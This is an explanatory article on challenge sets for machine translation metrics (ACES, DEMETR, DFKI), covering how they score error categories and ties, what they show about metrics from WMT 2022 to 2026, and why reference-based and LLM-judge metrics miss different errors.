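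SPAN-ACES allows two tests. The first gives credit only if the metric marks as errors exactly the words it should, so a metric that marks "child-friendly options" without the "of" gets none. The second checks whether the metric marks fewer errors in the good translation of a contrastive pair than in the incorrect one. The researchers also tried weighting the marked errors by severity, with 10 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and 1 for a minor one. They describe these rules as a starting point.

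### Turning preferences into scores

For each category, the researchers count the pairs in which the metric scored the good translation higher (concordant pairs) and the pairs in which it did not (discordant pairs). The tau-like score, named after a correlation statistic called Kendall's tau, is

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

A metric that gets 80 out of 100 pairs right and 20 wrong has a score of (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. The score runs from −1 to 1 and equals twice the share of correct pairs, minus one. A score of 0 means that half the pairs are right, so 0.6 is less impressive than it may look to someone used to ordinary correlations. A metric with that score gets one pair in five wrong, even though one translation in each pair is supposed to be clearly worse.

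The result for each metric is a profile of ten numbers. Moghe and colleagues also combine them into one, the ACES-Score:

ACES-Score = 5 × (τ addition + τ omission + τ mistranslation + τ overtranslation + τ undertranslation) + 1 × (τ untranslated + τ do not translate + τ real-world knowledge + τ wrong language) + 0.1 × τ punctuation

The weights add up to 29.1, so the score ranges from −29.1 (the metric gets every pair wrong) to 29.1 (it gets every pair right). The weights 5, 1 and 0.1 come from an MQM scheme for major errors, minor errors and minor punctuation errors. The researchers gave a weight of 1 to untranslated text, wrongly translated names and the wrong language because software or a human editor can easily spot these errors.

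Real-world knowledge also has a weight of 1, but for a different reason. The researchers did not expect metrics to have such knowledge and did not want to penalize them for lacking it. That makes sense for a fair comparison, but the weight therefore does not reflect how much harm the error does. Reporting that someone was attacked when they were murdered, for example, could matter a great deal.

The ACES-Score is itself an aggregate, so it can hide changes in how a metric handles individual kinds of error. If a new version of a metric falls from 0.5 to 0.3 on addition and rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on omission, its ACES-Score stays the same. The researchers intended the score as a quick way to notice that a metric has changed, and they advise against ranking metrics by it alone.

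### Two other designs

ACES covers many languages and kinds of error, but nobody checked every item by hand. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) controlled *DEMETR* more tightly. They took 100 sentences in each of ten languages, translated them into English with Google Translate, and corrected or replaced any translation that contained a critical mistake. They then altered the translations in 35 ways, each meant to change only one thing, and people checked the results. The alterations had to be plausible, such as changing the founding year of the Chinese consulate in Houston from 1979 to 1997.

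DEMETR largely reuses the same sentences for different errors, so if a metric does worse on wrong numbers than on missing words, the sentences are unlikely to be the reason. In ACES, the error categories come from different datasets and cover different languages, so part of a gap between two categories may be due to the text rather than the error.

Karpinska and colleagues also label each alteration as minor, major or critical. A repeated word is minor because readers can still understand the sentence. A wrong number is critical because readers can't tell that it is wrong. A few alterations are controls, such as replacing the translation with an unrelated sentence or with almost nothing.

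Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) took their errors from real systems. They had already built a test suite for translation systems between German and English, with at least 20 source sentences for each linguistic phenomenon and handwritten rules for recognising correct and incorrect translations. In *Linguistically Motivated Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics based on a Challenge Set*, Avramidis and Macketanz (2022) turned the suite into a test of metrics. They used outputs from 145 systems, which the rules had sorted into correct and incorrect with some supervision from linguists. For each source sentence, they randomly drew two correct outputs and one incorrect one. One correct output serves as the reference, and the other forms a contrastive pair with the incorrect output.

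| | ACES | DEMETR | DFKI set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 36,476 | About 31,000 | 19,347 |
| Phenomena | 68 | 35 | More than 100 |
| Languages | 146 language pairs | Ten languages into English | German to English and English to German |
| Source of the errors | Mostly scripts, some written by hand or taken from real output | Deliberate changes to machine translations | Output of real translation systems |
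| Checking | Automatic safeguards, with people checking some of the items | People checked all the items | Handwritten rules, supervised by linguists |

The DFKI phenomena, which include relative clauses, question tags and individual verb tenses, are mostly grammatical and much narrower than those in ACES. The sets therefore complement each other for someone choosing a metric for German and English, but neither alternative to ACES is useful for most of its other languages.

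### When both translations get the same score

The tau-like score counts a tie as a wrong answer, which penalizes metrics that use only a few different values, as LLM judges often do. Moghe and colleagues tested GEMBA-DA, which prompts a GPT model for a score from 0 to 100, and it produced only seven different scores across all of ACES. Suppose such a metric gets 60 pairs right, 10 wrong and 30 tied. Its tau-like score is (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. Breaking the ties at random would give it 75 correct pairs and a score of 0.5 on average, without making the metric any better at finding errors.

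*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows that the treatment of ties can distort ordinary meta-evaluation too. In human ratings of English-to-German translations from WMT 2022, 53% of pairs were tied, mostly because neither translation had any errors. The neural metric MetricX tied only 0.7% of pairs, while a GPT-4 judge tied about 70%. WMT had used several formulas to evaluate metrics, but none directly rewarded a metric for recognising two translations as equally good. The paper proposed a form of pairwise accuracy that does, measuring the share of all pairs that a metric either ranks correctly or correctly scores as equal. Because this could disadvantage metrics that rarely produce ties, the paper also proposed a procedure for introducing ties into their scores. By 2024, WMT's metrics task had adopted a form of pairwise accuracy, according to that year's results report, *Are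 LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*

On a challenge set, however, the new measure would make no difference. One translation in every pair is worse by design, so there are no true ties. The share of correct answers is then the number of concordant pairs divided by the total number of pairs, and tied scores count against the metric just as they do in the tau-like score. For example, a metric that gives the same score to 1979 and 1997 has missed the error.

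Leaving ties out could also favor metrics that gave tied scores in difficult cases. Deutsch and colleagues showed this with the formula WMT used in 2022, which was undefined for any source sentence whose translations all had the same score, so those sentences dropped out of the average. When the researchers rounded MetricX's scores to a few values, many difficult sentences dropped out and its correlation with human ratings rose sharply.

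Still, the tau-like score doesn't distinguish ties from wrong rankings. A metric that always gives both translations the same score gets −1, and so does one that always scores the incorrect translation higher. The first is useless for that category, but the second would lead developers to choose the wrong translation every time. Negative scores can therefore be misleading unless the number of ties is also reported.

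Ties also lower the expected score for random guessing, from 0 to −t if the metric ties on a share t of the pairs. WMT's random baseline for 2023 scored −0.116 on mistranslation. With more than 24,000 pairs, that is too far from zero to be random variation, but a tie rate of about 12% would explain it.

### Artificial errors and real ones

A script can produce errors that no translation system would make. In Amrhein and colleagues' example of overtranslation, the script replaces "film" with "cinema verite". In their example of undertranslation, it replaces "son" with "male offspring", which is clumsy but hardly less specific. The script used only the first meaning that WordNet lists for each noun, which they acknowledge may not suit the sentence. In such cases a metric may be reacting to strange wording rather than to the labelled error, so its score for the category may be too high or too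 low.

Part of ACES avoids this problem. The researchers read machine translations of FLORES sentences in a few language pairs and collected real errors. In one, a feathered dinosaur had "crumbs like the Velociraptor" instead of claws. They kept this as the incorrect translation and wrote two corrections, one with "claws", the word in the reference, and one with "talons". Comparing a metric's scores for the two corrections shows how much it depends on the exact wording of the reference. But this work is slow, and the real errors make up a small part of the set.

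The DFKI set consists entirely of real output, so it is less controlled. Its two translations can come from different systems and may differ in several ways, but the rules check only the phenomenon being tested. The translation with the right verb tense might have a worse mistake elsewhere, and a metric that reasonably scored it lower would be marked wrong. Avramidis and Macketanz suspect that some metrics erred because correct wording differed from the reference, but they say it is hard to know why a metric gave a particular score.

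Realism matters more for some errors and results than for others. A wrong year looks the same whether a script or a translation system produced it, so a metric that misses 1997 in place of 1979 in DEMETR would also miss it in the same sentence from a real system. A good score on artificial errors is weaker evidence than a failure, because real errors may take forms that the script never produces. ACES also contains some mistakes from the datasets it draws on, but these matter less because the comparison remains valid as long as the incorrect translation is still the worse of the two.

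### How often do the errors occur?

Category sizes in ACES reflect how easy the items were to make. Mistranslation makes up 67% of the set and "do not translate" 0.3%. No one claims that real errors occur in these proportions, so a metric's overall share of correct answers on ACES doesn't show how often the metric will be wrong in use.

Computing a score for each category avoids most of this problem, because a large category cannot then outweigh a small one. Developers can also combine these scores with their own data to estimate how often a metric will make each kind of error in practice. Suppose a metric gets 30% of wrong-number pairs wrong, and human annotators find that one in fifty of the choices a developer faces is between a right number and a wrong one. The metric would then choose a wrong number in about 0.6% of all cases. That may not matter to a company that translates novels,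 but it probably would to one that translates dosage instructions. An ordinary test set with only a handful of wrong numbers would have too few examples to establish the 30% error rate.

Smaller categories still give less precise scores. If a metric gets 80% of 100 items right, its tau-like score has a standard error of 0.08, so a difference of 0.1 between two metrics on "do not translate" could easily be chance. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to about 0.025.

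Category size also affects any average over items. In the German-to-English half of the DFKI set, verb tense, aspect and mood make up 45% of the items. Avramidis and Macketanz therefore report one average that counts every item equally and another that counts every category equally. The choice of average can reverse a ranking, as it does for two reference-free metrics, Cross-QE and COMETKiwi. Cross-QE scores higher (81% to 78%) when items count equally, but lower (76% to 78%) when categories do.

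### Different results from unchanged metrics

WMT ran metrics on ACES in 2022 and 2023, which should have shown how the field was progressing. But unchanged metrics gave different results in the two years for 2,659 items, about 7% of the set. BLEU's result on punctuation rose from 0.638 to 0.704, even though BLEU is a fixed formula. Moghe and colleagues think the organisers prepared the text differently each year, and that the handling of double quotation marks was one of the main causes.

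The fault was visible because some metrics were tested in both years. If all the metrics in 2023 had been new, the shift would have looked like a real change in quality. To compare the two years' versions of the same metrics fairly, the researchers left out the affected items and used the other 33,817. This reduced "do not translate", which contains many song titles in quotation marks, from 100 items to 76. A score on a challenge set therefore depends on the exact version of the text, including its quotation marks, as well as on the metric.

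### Ranking a pair and scoring a translation

A metric passes an item if it scores the good translation 0.812 and the incorrect one 0.811. The ranking is correct, but the gap is so small that almost any other difference between two translations could outweigh it.

Both ACES and DEMETR now come with a way to measure the size of the difference. Karpinska and colleagues compare the drop in score caused by an error with the drop caused by deleting almost the whole translation:

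z = (score of the original − score with the error) / (score of the original − score of an empty translation)

Suppose a metric gives the original 0.90, the version with the wrong year 0.88 and the empty one 0.10. Then z is 0.02/0.80, or 0.025, so the wrong year lowers the score a fortieth as much as having no translation. If a repeated word lowers the score a tenth as much as having no translation, the penalty for a minor error is four times as large as the penalty for a critical one, even though the metric ranks both pairs correctly. The value of z is rough because it depends heavily on the score for an empty translation, which is an unusual input.

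Moghe and colleagues rescale each metric's scores using its scores on ordinary translations from WMT. They subtract the metric's average WMT score from each score and divide by the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of its WMT scores. The metric's sensitivity is the average gap between the good and the incorrect translation on this new scale. If the middle half of a metric's WMT scores covers 0.10 points, a gap of 0.02 becomes 0.2. The choice of measure can matter a lot, since discourse errors were the easiest group of mistranslations by the tau-like score but the hardest by sensitivity.

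Neither measure shows that a metric's scores are calibrated, meaning that a given score always stands for the same quality. A company might publish every translation that scores above 0.8 and send the rest to a human editor. This works only if scores are comparable across sentences, but a contrastive pair only compares two translations of the same sentence. A metric could rank every pair correctly and still give a bad translation of an easy sentence a higher score than a good translation of a hard one. Testing calibration requires human ratings of individual translations. WMT's current challenge-set task has moved partway toward this by letting breakers also write items for metrics that mark errors, predict a quality score or pick out translations with no errors.

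### What happens once a set is public?

A challenge set is also a measure, so Goodhart's law can apply to it. ACES and DEMETR are freely available, and developers could train a metric on them or on new items made with the same scripts. Such a metric might learn to recognise patterns the scripts produce rather than the errors themselves. For example, it could learn that a sentence identical to the reference except for one name is usually wrong.

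Test data can also end up in training data by accident. ACES draws on well-known public datasets, and Moghe and colleagues worry that some of these were in the training data of the language models they tested. There is no evidence that anyone has trained a metric on ACES to improve its results, but little would prevent it.

Avramidis and Macketanz held back some of their test sentences for future evaluations. WMT goes further by inviting new sets every year, so developers cannot tune their metrics to items that do not exist yet. Older sets remain useful for tracking changes, although higher scores on them gradually become weaker evidence of improvement.

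Comparing sets can also help to show whether a metric has improved in general or only on the set it was trained on. If training on ACES made a metric better at catching wrong numbers in general, its results should also improve on DEMETR, where different people made the errors in a different way. If they improved only on ACES, the metric probably learned something specific to ACES. The comparison is less informative if both sets use similar methods, and both sometimes create an error by swapping one number for another.

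A challenge set is also limited to the errors its makers thought of, and new sets help by covering more. DEMETR, for example, consists of single sentences, so it cannot test whether a name stays the same from one paragraph to the next. WMT's examples of recent sets include one that covers African languages and another that tests how metrics score very poor translations, different varieties of a language, and empty translations.

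## Does any translation metric win in every error category?

No metric came first in every error category when WMT's participants scored the ACES challenge set in 2022 and 2023, and most of the category winners did badly in another category. The leading metrics of 2026 are LLM judges, which agree with people much better overall, but WMT's rankings don't break down their results by error type.

Moghe and colleagues compared only the metrics that scored all of ACES's language pairs, 24 in 2022 and 33 in 2023. Ten of these took part in both years, so there were 47 different metrics. The 2025 journal version of their article also gives 47, but the 2024 preprint gives 50.

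### Category winners in 2022 and 2023

| Category | Best in 2022 | Best in 2023 | Average of all metrics, 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | BERTScore, 0.880 | BERTScore, 0.872 | 0.290, 0.232 |
| Omission | UniTE-src, 0.930 | COMETKiwi, 0.918 | 0.713, 0.639 |
| Mistranslation | COMETKiwi, 0.631 | MetricX-23-QE-c, 0.721 | 0.389, 0.382 |
| Untranslated | chrF, 0.781 | chrF, 0.781 | 0.404, 0.349 |
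| Do not translate | chrF and BERTScore, 0.960 | chrF and tokengram_F, 0.960 | 0.735, 0.609 |
| Overtranslation | MetricX (XXL, MQM), 0.752 | XCOMET-Ensemble, 0.794 | 0.312, 0.314 |
| Undertranslation | MetricX (XL, MQM), 0.602 | MetricX-23-QE-b, 0.620 | 0.167, 0.187 |
| Real-world knowledge | MetricX (XL, DA), 0.740 | MetricX-23-c, 0.783 | 0.282, 0.289 |
| Wrong language | chrF, 0.691 | eBLEU, 0.771 | 0.075, −0.069 |
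| Punctuation | BERTScore, 0.849 | BERTScore, 0.844 | 0.578, 0.532 |
| ACES-Score (weighted total) | KG-BERTScore, 17.5 | COMETKiwi, 18.0 | 10.9, 10.0 |

The scores for single categories are tau-like. chrF, tokengram_F and eBLEU mainly measure overlap with the reference. BERTScore also compares the translation with the reference, but it matches words by the similarity of their numerical representations, so a synonym can count as a partial match. The other winners are neural metrics. UniTE-src, COMETKiwi, KG-BERTScore and the MetricX versions with "QE" in their names score translations without a reference. For the 2022 versions of MetricX, the brackets give the network's size and the kind of human ratings it was trained on (MQM or direct assessment).

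Seven metrics won or shared a category in 2022, and nine did in 2023. KG-BERTScore had the highest total in 2022 without winning any category. In 2023 its total nearly equaled COMETKiwi's (17.91 to 17.95), and it again won no category.

Some of these first places could easily be due to chance. On undertranslation in 2023, for example, four metrics scored between 0.612 and 0.620. But two categories have clear enough results to rule out an overall winner. On addition in 2022, BERTScore beat the runner-up by 0.09, but on undertranslation it got only 40% of the pairs right, while the best version of MetricX got 80%. No metric came close to matching both BERTScore on addition and MetricX on undertranslation. The same two categories rule out an overall winner in 2023.

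A metric can also come first in a category without being reliable there. COMETKiwi scored highest on mistranslation in 2022 but still got 18% of the pairs wrong. If one metric had matched the best score in all ten categories that year, its ACES-Score would have been 22.2, compared with KG-BERTScore's 17.5 and the maximum of 29.1.

### Best in one category, worst in another

A single metric's scores can vary more across error categories than scores vary between metrics. In 2022, BLEU scored 0.748 on addition and −0.856 on undertranslation, so it got 87% of the pairs right in the first category and 7% in the second. UniTE-src had the highest score of all 24 metrics on omission and the lowest on untranslated text (−0.615).

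MetricX-23-QE-c is the clearest example from 2023 of a metric that ranks first in one category and last in another. It got 86% of the mistranslation pairs right, more than any other metric. In the wrong-language category it scored −0.712, the lowest of all 33 metrics, which means that in 86% of those pairs it did not score the translation in the requested language higher. A developer could make up for this weakness with software that identifies languages. BLEU's weakness on undertranslation is harder to fix because no simple check can detect when a word is too general.

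KG-BERTScore had the highest total in 2022 without coming first in any category. It was second on addition (0.790), one of the five categories with a weight of 5, and did fairly well in the other four. On untranslated text, which has a weight of 1, it scored −0.456 and came second to last. chrF came first or tied for first in three categories and scored above 0.6 in six, but its total ranked 21st out of 24 because it did badly on overtranslation and undertranslation. Moghe and colleagues acknowledge that their weights can produce artificial gains and losses of this kind. They also warn that developers might game the ACES-Score by concentrating on the heavily weighted categories.

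Some metrics are still better than others. In 2022, COMET-22 beat the older COMET-QE in all ten categories, and one version of MetricX beat MS-COMET-22, Microsoft's variant of COMET, in all ten as well. For each of the other 22 metrics, no single rival did at least as well in every category, although some of the margins are small enough to be due to chance.

Different metrics also lead within mistranslation, the largest category. COMETKiwi ranked first on the category as a whole in 2022, but UniTE-ref ranked first on discourse errors such as wrong pronouns (0.776). A version of MetricX ranked first on the hallucination group (0.713), which covers wrong numbers, names and dates. COMETKiwi scored 0.493 on that group, so it got about one pair in four wrong.

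COMET-20, the 2020 version of COMET, scored 0.016 on the hallucination group. It preferred the right number, name or date only slightly more than half the time, so the wrong year in the Green sentence looks less like an isolated accident. It scored 0.641 on discourse errors and 0.808 on omission. Its overall score for mistranslation, 0.378, doesn't show how little it helps with numbers and names.

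### Did newer versions improve everywhere?

Some teams entered a metric in 2022 and a new version in 2023. Amrhein and colleagues subtracted the old scores from the new ones, using the 33,817 items that WMT's change in text preparation had not affected.

| Category | KG-BERTScore | COMETKiwi to COMETKiwi-XL | COMETKiwi to COMETKiwi-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | −0.251 | −0.120 | −0.004 |
| Omission | +0.103 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
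| Mistranslation | +0.077 | −0.005 | +0.013 |
| Untranslated | +0.266 | 0.000 | +0.142 |
| Do not translate | 0.000 | −0.395 | −0.553 |
| Overtranslation | +0.119 | +0.027 | +0.035 |
| Undertranslation | +0.077 | −0.019 | −0.021 |
| Real-world knowledge | +0.107 | −0.020 | +0.100 |
| Wrong language | −0.618 | −0.014 | −0.173 |
| Punctuation | +0.264 | −0.037 | +0.004 |
| ACES-Score | +0.40 | −1.04 | −0.38 |

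After its developers replaced one component, BERTScore, with a neural reference-free metric, KG-BERTScore improved in seven categories and became much worse in two. Its total rose only slightly, so someone who looked only at the total would think little had changed. Its new scores by category are almost the same as COMETKiwi's, identical for wrong language and 0.002 apart for addition, so the two leaders of 2023 hardly count as independent successes.

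The XL and XXL versions of COMETKiwi use larger networks than the original, but both had lower total scores. The XL version improved only on overtranslation. The XXL version improved noticeably on untranslated text and real-world knowledge, but became far worse at recognising names and titles that should stay in the original language. The comparison for that category uses only 76 items, but a drop of 0.553 is too large to be due to chance.

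Amrhein and colleagues also compare COMET-22 with its successor XCOMET, but their figures seem to be wrong. They report that XCOMET-Ensemble gained 0.595 on addition, although COMET-22 scored 0.333 in 2022 and XCOMET-Ensemble 0.311 in 2023. In nearly every category, the reported changes are close to what subtracting the 2022 scores of a MetricX version would give, so the researchers probably subtracted the wrong metric's scores. Subtracting COMET-22's scores from the main results gives a gain of 0.9 on the total, not the reported 4.2. XCOMET-Ensemble scored higher than COMET-22 on mistranslation (by 0.097), overtranslation (0.104), undertranslation (0.074) and real-world knowledge (0.134). It scored lower on untranslated text (by 0.157), "do not translate" (0.120) and wrong language (0.105). These differences are approximate because they include the items that the text preparation affected.

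A metric can improve in most error categories at once. Cometoid22, a reference-free metric trained to imitate COMET-22, was entered in three versions, each trained on more data than the one before. The last version beat the first in eight of the ten categories, tied in one and lost only on punctuation. But the pattern of strengths and weaknesses hardly changed. All three versions did well on overtranslation and omission and got most of the addition pairs wrong.

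### Does the result depend on ACES or its scoring?

DEMETR supports the main finding. Amrhein and colleagues say its results for a set of standard metrics are similar to their own, in that performance varies widely between kinds of error and often no metric clearly wins. DEMETR largely reuses the same sentences for different errors, so differences between texts are unlikely to explain this pattern.

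Karpinska and colleagues built DEMETR and found that neural metrics did much better overall than metrics that count matching words, though the neural metrics had different weaknesses. BERTScore was very sensitive to untranslated words but only weakly sensitive to changes of gender, while COMET was much more sensitive to a repeated word than to a change in verb aspect. The error types in the two sets overlap only in part, so DEMETR confirms the general pattern but not which metric wins each category.

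The choice of measure matters more, and different metrics rank first when the measure is sensitivity, the average gap between the scores of the two translations. Moghe and colleagues report sensitivity for nine of the leading metrics of 2023. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, had the highest sensitivity in seven of the ten categories. Its sensitivity on mistranslation was 1.566, compared with 0.903 for the next best metric. Yet its tau-like score for mistranslation was only 0.153, one of the lower results that year.

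A metric would produce this pattern if it often gave both translations the same score but deducted many points when it detected an error. Scaling may also contribute, because a metric whose scores usually lie close together gets a higher sensitivity for the same score difference. By either measure, no metric leads in every error category. MS-COMET-QE-22 had the highest sensitivity on untranslated text, and BLEURT-20, an older neural metric, had the highest on wrong language and punctuation.

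Metrics that mark errors directly had the same problem on SPAN-ACES. A method that derives the marks from COMET-22, by checking how closely each word in the translation matches the words in the source and the reference, was the best at locating errors. It reached an F1 score of 26.9 out of 100, where F1 combines the share of marks that are correct with the share of errors that the metric finds. XCOMET-XL and GEMBA-MQM reached only 10.6 and 8.7, although their developers designed them to mark errors.

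The order changed when the researchers used the marks to choose the better translation in each pair. GEMBA-MQM, with its errors weighted by severity, was first in six of the ten categories. The COMET-22 method was first on addition (0.598) but scored −0.770 on omission. A method that checks the translation word by word can be expected to fail there, because an omission leaves no wrong word to mark. Versions of UniTE were first in the remaining three categories.

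### LLM judges since 2023

The early results for LLM judges were poor. GEMBA-MQM came 24th out of 33 on the ACES-Score in 2023. Moghe and colleagues also prompted three models for a plain score. The best, GEMBA-DA, got −0.02 with references and −12.0 without. The other two, small open models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, did worse than the random baseline. The researchers concluded that LLM-based methods were unreliable, which was a fair description of those models but is weak evidence about LLM judges in 2026.

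In WMT's 2025 evaluation, Lavie and colleagues tested 48 metrics, including 12 general-purpose language models that all received the same prompt. At the system level, they measured how well each metric agreed with people about which of two translation systems was better and how certain the difference was. At the segment level, they used a form of pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicted ties.

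The 2026 results come from *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a paper on Tencent's translation models that reproduces them from that year's findings report by Lavie and colleagues. The segment-level measure was different in 2026. It correlates differences between a metric's scores with differences between human scores, so the size of a difference matters as well as its direction. The language pairs were also different, so the numbers in this table can be compared within a column but not across years.

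| Metric | 2025, systems | 2025, segments | 2026, systems | 2026, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 in 2025, GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

In 2025, LLM judges were best at ranking systems but did badly on single segments. Claude 4, for example, scored 0.833 on systems and only 0.352 on segments. The best segment-level metric was YiSi-1 (0.558), which compares words much as BERTScore does, and chrF came next. This surprised the organisers because neural metrics trained on human ratings had done better in previous years. They point out that the texts were longer and deliberately difficult and the languages more varied. LLM-based metrics came first at both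 levels on the two language pairs without references, which chrF and YiSi-1 need.

By 2026, LLM judges also led on segments. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest among the official entries at both levels (0.924 on systems and 0.736 on segments), with GPT-5.6 Sol just behind. The change in the segment-level measure may account for part of the reversal. A change in the references may have contributed too. In 2025, professionals translated them from scratch, while those in WMT (2026) were either corrected machine translations or generated and selected automatically.

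Using an LLM did not guarantee a good result. gemba-poly, which uses the older Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 0.697 over the two levels, below the conventional metric chrF at 0.746. These scores come from a table in *Hy-MT3* and contradict the paper's statement that all LLM-based metrics clearly outperformed conventional ones.

### What the new rankings leave open

A metric can do well in these rankings without being able to detect accuracy errors. The 2025 task included a control called sentinel-cand, which is given only the translation, without the source or the reference, so it cannot detect a wrong year or a missing sentence. Yet it scored 0.494 at segment level, slightly higher than GPT-4.1. Judging how a text reads was evidently enough to agree with people fairly often on that test.

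Most of WMT's recent human ratings can't supply the missing categories either. In 2025, WMT used ESA, in which raters do not name the category of an error, for 14 of the 16 language pairs. For 2026, it collected ratings with the cESA protocol, and none of that year's main tasks required metrics to identify the kind of error.

Tencent's own LLM judge, TransRubric, does name a type and a severity for each error it reports. On the 2026 data it averaged 0.832 over the two levels, against 0.830 for the official entry that used the same model. Tencent also compared it with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between English and Chinese. TransRubric chose the same translation as the expert standard in 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and seven of them scored lower than TransRubric. The standard was an expert revision of the annotators' own scores, which may have favoured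 the annotators. Both tests concern overall quality, so a judge could pass them while regularly mislabelling errors or missing one type altogether.

WMT's challenge sets come closer to testing separate kinds of error. The recent ones include MSLC25, which covers very poor and empty translations, and SSA-MTE, which covers African languages. Lavie and colleagues summarise the 2025 findings as four major weaknesses:

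- Metrics can give good scores to fluent text that has nothing to do with the source.
- They have systematic gender biases.
- They are unstable on poor translations and unusual cases.
- They agree poorly with people on languages with little training data.

These findings describe the metrics as a group, and one of the 48 may have avoided most of the problems. They do show that even metrics placed high in the main ranking still needed such tests. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset of translations with controlled quality in several languages, also showed that nine widely used metrics score equally good translations differently depending on the language. A metric could therefore have the best average score in an error category and still trail others in some languages.

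GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash or another recent judge could therefore still be the best available metric for every error category in ACES, including additions, omissions and wrong numbers. Their overall results make a lead in many categories plausible, but the metric with the highest total in 2022 won no category, so a lead in all of them can't be assumed. Running the new judges on ACES would test this directly, although its examples are public and may have been in their training data. ACES also can't test how metrics score whole documents, which WMT now emphasizes, so even a metric that won all ten categories might miss a pronoun that is wrong only because of something in the previous paragraph.

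## Why do different metrics miss different errors?

Metrics miss different errors mainly because they use different evidence. A metric that relies on the reference can miss an error that only the source reveals, while one that uses only the source may fail to penalize text in the wrong language. Neural metrics also inherit weaknesses from the language models they are built on and from the human ratings they are trained to predict.

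### Many metrics barely use the source

Moghe and colleagues tested how much metrics use the source with 4,766 ACES items in which only the source shows which translation is right, such as the sentence about the female baker. UniTE, a neural metric, receives the source, the reference and the translation. For jobs stereotypically associated with men, it scored the male translation higher in about 97% of items when the source described a man and about 95% when it described a woman. COMET-22 showed the opposite bias. When the source described a man in a job associated with women, it scored the right translation higher only 19% of the time. If the source has little influence on the score, the result depends on biases the metric learned in training, so two metrics can fail on opposite items.

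Reference-free metrics did much better on these items than their reference-based relatives:

| Reference-based metric | Average tau-like score | Reference-free relative | Average tau-like score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23 | 0.001 | MetricX-23-QE-b | 0.64 |
| UniTE | 0.027 | UniTE-src | 0.552 |
| MS-COMET-22 | 0.102 | MS-COMET-QE-22 | 0.255 |
| COMET-22 | 0.333 | COMETKiwi | 0.557 |
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.522 | XCOMET-QE-Ensemble | 0.662 |

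MetricX-23 does not use the source, so it could not score better than about zero. For example, it always treated "since" in the reference as meaning "from the time when". That was right for all 106 items with this meaning and wrong for all 106 in which the source meant "because". UniTE scored barely better, even though it uses the source.

In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) kept a good translation fixed and replaced either its source or its reference with an unrelated sentence. From German to English, COMET's average score fell from 0.890 with the correct inputs to 0.428 with the wrong reference, but only to 0.846 with the wrong source. Across all the language pairs, replacing the reference changed the score on average more than ten times as much as replacing the source, and it had the larger effect in 99.54% of examples.

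Unrelated references are rare in practice, so the ratio may exaggerate how much the reference dominates in ordinary use. Using the wrong source lowered the translation's score by only 5%, which is harder to justify because a translation unrelated to its source is about as inadequate as a translation can be.

A likely reason is that the source and the reference nearly always mean the same thing in the training data. Comparing two English sentences is easier than comparing an English one with a German one, so a network can predict ratings well without learning much about the source. But a reference can be specific where the source is ambiguous. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", an example from Gain and colleagues, the proposal could be either man's. If the reference makes it Mohan's, a metric that relies on the reference will penalise a translation that correctly keeps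 the ambiguity.

### Similar wording still raises the score

Reference-based neural metrics still give higher scores to translations that use the reference's own words, although they are supposed to recognise a correct translation however it is worded. In ACES items like the "claws" and "talons" one, using a synonym instead of the reference's word lowered these metrics' average tau-like score by 0.21 for hallucinated words, 0.32 for overly literal translations and 0.43 for untranslated words. A drop of 0.43 means the metrics got about one more pair in five wrong. The scores of reference-free metrics hardly changed.

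Moghe and colleagues also used incorrect translations that share most of their words with the reference but mean something else. Reference-based metrics averaged 0.05 on these, little better than guessing, while reference-free metrics averaged 0.24. On wrong names and numbers, reference-based metrics also got worse much faster than reference-free ones as difficulty increased over three levels.

This helps explain why BERTScore and chrF do well in some categories and badly in others. An added phrase has no counterpart in the reference, so comparing words reveals it. In the overtranslation and undertranslation items, the incorrect translation is the reference with one word changed, while the good translation is a paraphrase, so a metric that compares words scores the incorrect one higher. These items probably make such metrics look worse than they would on real output, where a word that is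 too general seldom appears in a sentence otherwise identical to the reference.

### Multilingual models blur the difference between languages

Many neural metrics build on a multilingual language model, which represents sentences with the same meaning similarly in any language. This lets a metric compare a German source with an English translation, but it can also obscure which language the translation is in. A source sentence copied unchanged matches the source perfectly, and some reference-free metrics almost always scored such copies higher than real translations. COMETKiwi and MS-COMET-QE-22 did not when the whole sentence was copied, so building on a multilingual model does not make this failure inevitable.

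A reference in the right language usually prevents this mistake, but it helps less when the two languages are closely related. For example, many names are spelled the same in Hindi and Marathi. In the wrong-language items, the wrong-language text is also a human translation, while the good translation is machine output that may have lost some meaning. A metric that compares only meaning can therefore score the wrong-language text higher. This explanation fits the low scores in that category, but a proper test would change only the metric's base model.

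### Human ratings mix adequacy and fluency

Even a metric that used all its inputs well would depend on the ratings it learned from, which combine adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) with fluency (whether it reads well). *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) shows that, past some point, a system can improve one only by sacrificing some of the other.

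In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) looked for this conflict among real systems. They divided the MQM errors in five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024 into adequacy and fluency errors. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency. A metric that outputs a single number has to rank one of the two systems higher.

WMT's human scores mostly reflect adequacy. The total MQM score picked the same better system as adequacy alone in 96% of pairs, but the same one as fluency alone in only 76%. This is because MQM penalizes adequacy errors more heavily, and because the systems in WMT's data differed more in adequacy than in fluency, which gave adequacy more influence on the ranking. A metric that tracks adequacy therefore does well at WMT, and developers who want to place high there have a reason to build one.

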